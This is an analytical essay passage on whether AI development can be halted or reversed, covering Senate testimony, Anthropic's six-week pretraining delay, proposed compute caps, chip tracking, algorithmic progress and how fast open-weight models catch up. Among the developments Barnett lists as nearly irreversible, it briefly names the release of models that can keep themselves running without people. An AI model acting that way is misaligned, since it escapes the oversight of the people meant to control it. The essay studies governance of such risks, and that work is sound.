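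William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company NVIDIA, told the senators, "The AI genie is already out of the bottle." He said that researchers had published the algorithms widely and that anyone could send AI software around the world at the press of a button. Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first hearing, adding that AI was "exploding" globally. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said about a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the AI business to a gold rush with very few law enforcers.

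The image of the genie merges three claims:

- Nobody can recall the AI that already exists.
- Nobody can prevent the development of more capable AI.
- Rivals will not stop, so it is useless or dangerous for anyone to stop alone.

Dally's facts support only the claim about existing AI. If people around the world hold copies of a program, no government is likely to get them all back. But nobody holds a copy of a model that hasn't been trained yet. In the passage that Leach quotes, Dally mentions algorithms and software but not chips, which his company sells and which nobody can send electronically.

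Booker and Blumenthal were talking mainly about other people's behaviour. Blumenthal may well have been right that companies would not stop for a letter from worried experts. Two of the witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed such a letter in 2023. It asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. But Blumenthal's reason was the lack of rules, and he was chairing a subcommittee that could have proposed some. One senator cannot pass a law, though, and he may have been guessing how his colleagues would vote. Such guesses can become outdated, and the essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world.

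Leach also finds the belief in inevitability in the testimony of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman said that his company could give people time to adjust to the technology, or could build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once. He did not mention not building it. Leach admits that Altman never said outright that AI was inevitable, so this is an interpretation, though a reasonable one.

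Leach sees a contradiction in the industry's position, since its representatives described AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that regulation might stall it. They could reply that AI will certainly arrive somewhere, and that regulation threatens only America's lead. Dally did warn the senators about preserving that lead. But that argument depends on what rivals such as China would do, and saying that the genie is out of the bottle doesn't strengthen it.

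Leach quotes passages as representative but does not count how often each theme came up, so the study cannot show how common the genie argument was. Leach also puts industry representatives at ten of sixteen participants, which does not match the figure of 21 witnesses. Leach is openly critical of the AI companies, which may have affected the choice of passages. But the quotations are on the public record, and in them a senior executive and a senator use the same image to say that it was too late.

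### One company's pause

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also testified at the hearings. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which describes the arrival of powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that its discovery was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor, or perhaps once they had learned to control fire. He also argued that if one company held back, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies did so, authoritarian governments would carry on.

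Amodei added in a footnote that Joy's essay had affected him deeply when he read it 25 years earlier, but he did not think broad relinquishment was the answer. He did think democracies could slow down slightly if they denied advanced chips to authoritarian rivals, gained a lead of a few years, and used some of that time to build AI more carefully.

That plan is hard to reconcile with the remark about fire. If denying a country chips can set it back for years, building powerful AI takes more than a simple recipe. Even if somebody was bound to discover the recipe, people might still have some choice about when to use it.

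*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the speed of AI development. It said that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since the summer. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf's own view was close to Brown and Duguid's. He wrote that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, since regulation changes what is profitable, but he did not trust the companies to regulate themselves.

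On 30 November Amodei announced that his own company, Anthropic, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend, and to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work and that its existing models stayed available.

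Amodei's position changed less between January and November than the titles suggest. Both times, he argued against stopping because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In January he had allowed for a slight slowdown, and six weeks is arguably no more than that. But by November he thought slowing down was necessary, and he proposed laws to make every leading company do it.

The delay will probably make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. The next day, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic put off a training run but did not stop its research. Its staff can keep testing ideas and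 improving their methods, and the run will presumably benefit from those improvements.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to help develop more capable ones. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei wants the law to require, would delay it by about four months. Researchers would lose little time because they could keep working with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. In September Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two", much longer than either estimate. These are forecasts about a process nobody has seen, and both sets of figures come from the same group's modelling, so they do not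 confirm each other.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop, has compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he writes that Amodei's offer amounts to slowing down to about 85 km/h.

Anthropic's delay is a pause, so it is only weak evidence about whether AI can be given up. It does count against the crudest form of the claim that AI development is inevitable, because training runs happen only when people decide to start them. A leading company chose to hold back its next model, and Amodei wrote that it would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

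But the delay is a weak test of whether a company would give up something it badly wanted. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, yet a company can lose six weeks and still compete. The delay also doesn't show that rivals would do the same, because they had not promised to wait.

Outsiders also have no easy way to check what a company does during a pause. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic might just have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to a later stage of training, as it would have done anyway. There is no evidence that it had, but the question illustrates a problem Joy described in 2000, which is how to distinguish the work people have given up from the work they are still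 allowed to do.

The estimate of 2 to 3 days applies to one company that delayed one stage of its work while its own research and everyone else's continued, so it does not show that pausing is pointless, either. The forecasters who produced the estimate want a much broader pause, covering research as well as training, followed by an international agreement.

Six weeks is also too short for people to forget what they know, and far less than the two generations that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind. Anthropic's staff will start no training runs until January, but they will still have their models, methods and colleagues.

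## Which parts of AI could be taken back

A government that wanted to stop AI development would have to deal with trained models, published methods, chips and skilled people, some of which would be much easier to control than others. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, asks how governments might lose the ability to stop, even if they later decided that they had to.

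### What a halt would need

In the halt Barnett describes, governments would cap the training compute, or total amount of calculation, used to train any one model. To enforce the cap, they would gather all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips as they left the factory. They would also restrict research that lets people train equally capable models with less compute, since it would weaken the cap. Countries would have to let one another check that they were complying, because none would hold back for long if it suspected its rivals of cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust, so Barnett thinks such checks are possible, though unlikely today.

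The plan would let people keep using existing AI models, so the claim that those models can't be recalled is no objection to it.

The plan depends on existing models not being "catastrophically dangerous". Barnett defines this term broadly, to cover any model that could cause a catastrophe or substantially help someone build a model that could, and any model that people could modify to do either. Companies already use their models to help develop the next ones, and if that help becomes substantial enough, governments will have to control who runs models as well as who trains them, which Barnett expects to be much harder.

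The paper lists 15 developments that could make a halt unachievable and rates how easily governments could reverse each. Barnett rates five as almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new approaches that make the cap irrelevant, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of models that can keep themselves running without people. Six more would be difficult to reverse, including losing track of existing chips and society coming to depend on AI. The four reversible ones are the influence of AI companies, states' refusal to accept inspections, weak enforcement, and ways of evading the monitoring of chips.

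These ratings are the judgment of one author, who wants a halt and so has a reason to stress that time is short. The general pattern is still believable, because governments can reverse a decision about inspections but cannot undo the discovery of a method. Something rated "almost impossible to reverse" may not have happened yet.

### Copies of a model

Model weights are the easiest part of AI to copy. Barnett puts the weights of the top open-weight models, which anyone can download, at about 1 terabyte. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the weights of a larger model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, consist of 2.8 trillion numbers. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which still fits on a single hard drive.

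Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI work, but running it takes only a few. Inspectors would have far more trouble finding every room with a few chips than a building with 100,000. The hardware needed for a given level of performance also falls quickly. According to *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, models small enough to run on consumer GPUs match the best AI performance within a year.

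A company that regretted training a model could delete the weights, but it would struggle to prove to others, such as a rival government, that no copy was left. Ordinary training spreads copies over many chips and saves many versions of the model. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

Nuclear weapons offer little guidance on whether released model weights can be taken back. A country that wants a second warhead needs more fissile material and more work, whereas a second copy of a model costs almost nothing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, reports that the release of model weights has no direct nuclear parallel. The claim that an invention cannot be undone therefore applies about as strongly as it can to weights that are already public, though those weights do not by themselves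 produce better models.

### Chips

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to fissile material. A few factories make nearly all of the most advanced ones, and those factories rely on a handful of suppliers for special memory and for the machines that print circuits. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Barnett thinks tracking new chips would be much easier than finding those already sold, and warns that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing fast.

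The comparison with fissile material has limits. Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. Every bomb also needs its own plutonium or uranium, so a government that controls the material controls the number of bombs, whereas controlling large groups of chips can prevent the training of new models but cannot stop people from running old ones on a few chips. But chips wear out and become outdated within years, while plutonium lasts for millennia, so if chip production stopped or came under control, the untracked stock would gradually matter less.

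Chip making may also be the part of AI that people could most easily forget how to do. Barnett calls it one of the most complex industrial processes ever developed, and says new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. It presumably involves a great deal of tacit knowledge. If the factories closed for two generations, later engineers might well have to reinvent much of the process. But nobody is likely to close them for that long, since the same industry makes chips for phones, cars and hospitals.

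### Why a fixed cap would not last

Published methods remain public, and researchers keep improving them. This algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability now takes 100 times the compute that a government cap allows. If the requirement shrinks by a factor of *r* each year, it will reach the cap after log 100 ÷ log *r* years, which is about 4.2 years if *r* is 3 and 1.1 years if *r* is 60. The government could keep the ability out of reach only by repeatedly lowering the cap. At the slower rate, the requirement falls about 59,000-fold in ten years, so the government would have to lower the cap about 590-fold. Eventually the cap would apply to small groups of chips that nobody is tracking. Barnett thinks limits on compute would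 probably become unworkable if someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer GPU.

If research also slowed, to a gain of 1.5 times a year, the same ability would take more than 11 years to come under the original cap. This is why the plan includes limits on research, and Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months would need them. Those limits would be unpopular. They would also be hard to check, because it is easier for an inspector to count chips than to tell what a researcher is thinking about.

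The range of 3 to 60 is so wide that it leaves unclear whether a cap would last one year or four. One recent estimate falls near the low end. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found that methods shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given test score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or by a factor of 3 to 4 per year. That excludes improvements that companies kept to themselves, so the full rate was probably higher.

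All these rates also come from years when companies could experiment freely. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho points out that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, partly to test whether new methods still work at a large scale. A cap that ruled out such tests might slow algorithmic progress even without a ban on research, though nobody knows by how much.

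### How much skill protects

Relatively few people can currently advance AI. Barnett argues that this would help a halt, because inspectors could interview them regularly and a government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret programme unnoticed. AI that could do the research itself would remove much of this advantage, since a government could run more copies of a model instead of hiring people.

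It is hard to say how much of these researchers' knowledge is tacit. Mertens and colleagues give the best evidence on know-how in general. They compared the scores of 809 language models from 2022 to 2025 on a single test, and estimated how much of the difference came from compute, the date and the company. For the best models, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the performance. Know-how mattered more among smaller models, where some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same result. Even within a single company, the compute efficiency of models varied by a factor of about 40.

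So for anyone trying to build the best model in the world, chips seem to be a bigger obstacle than skill. But the study does not measure tacit knowledge directly. Its "secret sauce" includes private data and other things that a departing employee could carry off on a disk. The study also covers only organisations that can already train a language model, so it would miss any skill that all of them share. A cap on compute would make know-how more important than it is now, because developers could improve a model only by getting more out of the same compute.

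Know-how spreads quickly in AI. Researchers change jobs and gossip, Ho writes, and once one company has shown that something is possible, others try harder to work out how. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several rivals followed within months. The Soviet Union took four years to copy the American bomb, though much of that work was producing the plutonium.

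A finished model can also help to train its rivals. Developers have a strong model write large numbers of answers, then train a weaker model on them. Ho tentatively estimates that this can reduce the compute they need several-fold. Developers can also catch up in other ways. According to the newsletter Interconnects, copying from American models played at most a small part in Kimi K3, which came close to the best American systems with far fewer resources.

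AI also differs from the bomb in how easily skill can be copied. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument depends on skill that people can neither write down nor easily copy. Nobody can read a trained model's weights as instructions either, but anyone can copy them, and each copy keeps the model's abilities for as long as someone keeps the file.

This is an inference from how weights work, but some recent research is consistent with it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports that further training let models predict people's preferences better than they could have using only what the models could put into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) suggests that language models can learn from experts' decisions and then describe the knowledge behind them, which would make tacit knowledge explicit.

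Others doubt that models can absorb all the knowledge that matters. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises the dispute. One side holds that language models can acquire tacit knowledge. Collins, the sociologist who studied the TEA laser, and a co-author named Thorne disagree. They argue that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using judgment formed in conversation within small expert groups, which language models cannot currently reach. If they are right, a saved model could not fully replace a research team that had broken up.

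Even so, a long hiatus would probably destroy less skill in AI than in weapon design. The people who know how to manage a huge training run would retire, and some of their knowledge would be lost. But their successors would still have the published methods, along with old models that could write code and answer questions about those methods.

### How long an ability stays in few hands

If a company develops a new ability and withholds it, others will usually develop it too. The lag between closed and open-weight models roughly indicates how long that takes. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by finding the first publicly available closed model that matched the best open one. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

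How far open models lag behind the frontier depends on what is measured. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Earlier in the year, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the longer figure may be closer to the truth.

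Anthropic's experience fits this range. In April 2026 it limited access to a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that a downloadable Chinese model now had similarly strong abilities. The delay was short but useful, because in those months Anthropic helped selected organisations find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

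None of these figures measures how long it takes to acquire the skill. Open developers are also held back by a lack of money and chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two of the main Chinese developers, combined. A new training run might take three months even for a company that knew exactly what to do. The companies behind open models also have experts who have been working on the same problems all along, so a country that started with no experienced staff could take much longer, as most newcomers to the bomb did. Raschka adds that closed companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the real lag is longer.

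The lag also reflects a world in which everyone is racing. If a halt worked, open developers would have no newer closed models to catch up with, and their own large training runs would stop too.

### Irreversibility as a reason to wait

People usually cite irreversibility to argue that stopping is pointless. It can also be a reason to go slowly, as Bill Joy thought. *Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), develops this second argument in a mathematical model.

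In their model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. People can learn more by expanding it or by waiting. Expanding it is risky because its level can never go down again. Waiting is costly because people value a benefit less the later it comes. A company chooses how fast to expand, but it may gain more than society does if things go well, or lose less if they go badly. The regulator therefore sets a cap for each period, and raises it as evidence comes in. The charge the company pays in period *t* is

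charge(*t*) = 0 if level(*t*) ≤ cap(*t*), and infinite otherwise.

The company can go as slowly as it likes at no charge, but it can never exceed the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the company is learning or exactly what it wants. If the number of technology levels is finite, it is also the only such rule the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

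Waiting can be worthwhile if it reveals whether a technology is safe. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be safe, bringing a benefit of 100, or dangerous, doing harm of 100. Going ahead now is worth zero on average. If a year's wait would reveal the answer, society could go ahead only if the technology is safe, for an average gain of 50, or 47.5 if people value next year's benefits 5 per cent less than this year's. But if the technology is 99 per cent likely to be safe, going ahead now is worth 98 on average, while waiting is worth about 94 with the same discount. Waiting also has no benefit, whatever the odds, if people would learn nothing from it.

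The argument for a pause therefore depends on what people would learn or fix in the meantime. Koh and Sanguanmoo say their model can also allow for safety work done during the wait. But they think the 2023 call for a six-month pause now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. That is a fair point about 2023 but a weaker guide to the future, because a technology that might do irreversible harm can seem safe until the harm happens.

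The model assumes irreversibility, so it is not evidence that AI is irreversible. It also includes only one company and a regulator who can enforce any cap, which leaves out the rivals who make real governments and companies afraid to slow down. Barnett adds that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early, starting with fairly cheap steps such as tracking chips. Uncertainty alone would not justify an immediate halt, which would be expensive if the danger turned out to be small or far off. It is a better argument for the cheap steps, because they keep the choice open.

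Nuclear history may be most useful for dealing with rivals, despite the differences that Hatz lists. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, it changes faster than international institutions do, and people don't agree about its danger as they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Hatz thinks the comparison can still help, partly by showing what failed. According to one work in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy because it saw an attempt to preserve American dominance. China might see a cap on training the same way if it came into force while American companies had the best models. There is more hope for inspections according to another work in the review, which concludes that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if governments concentrate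 on chips and prepare the methods in advance.
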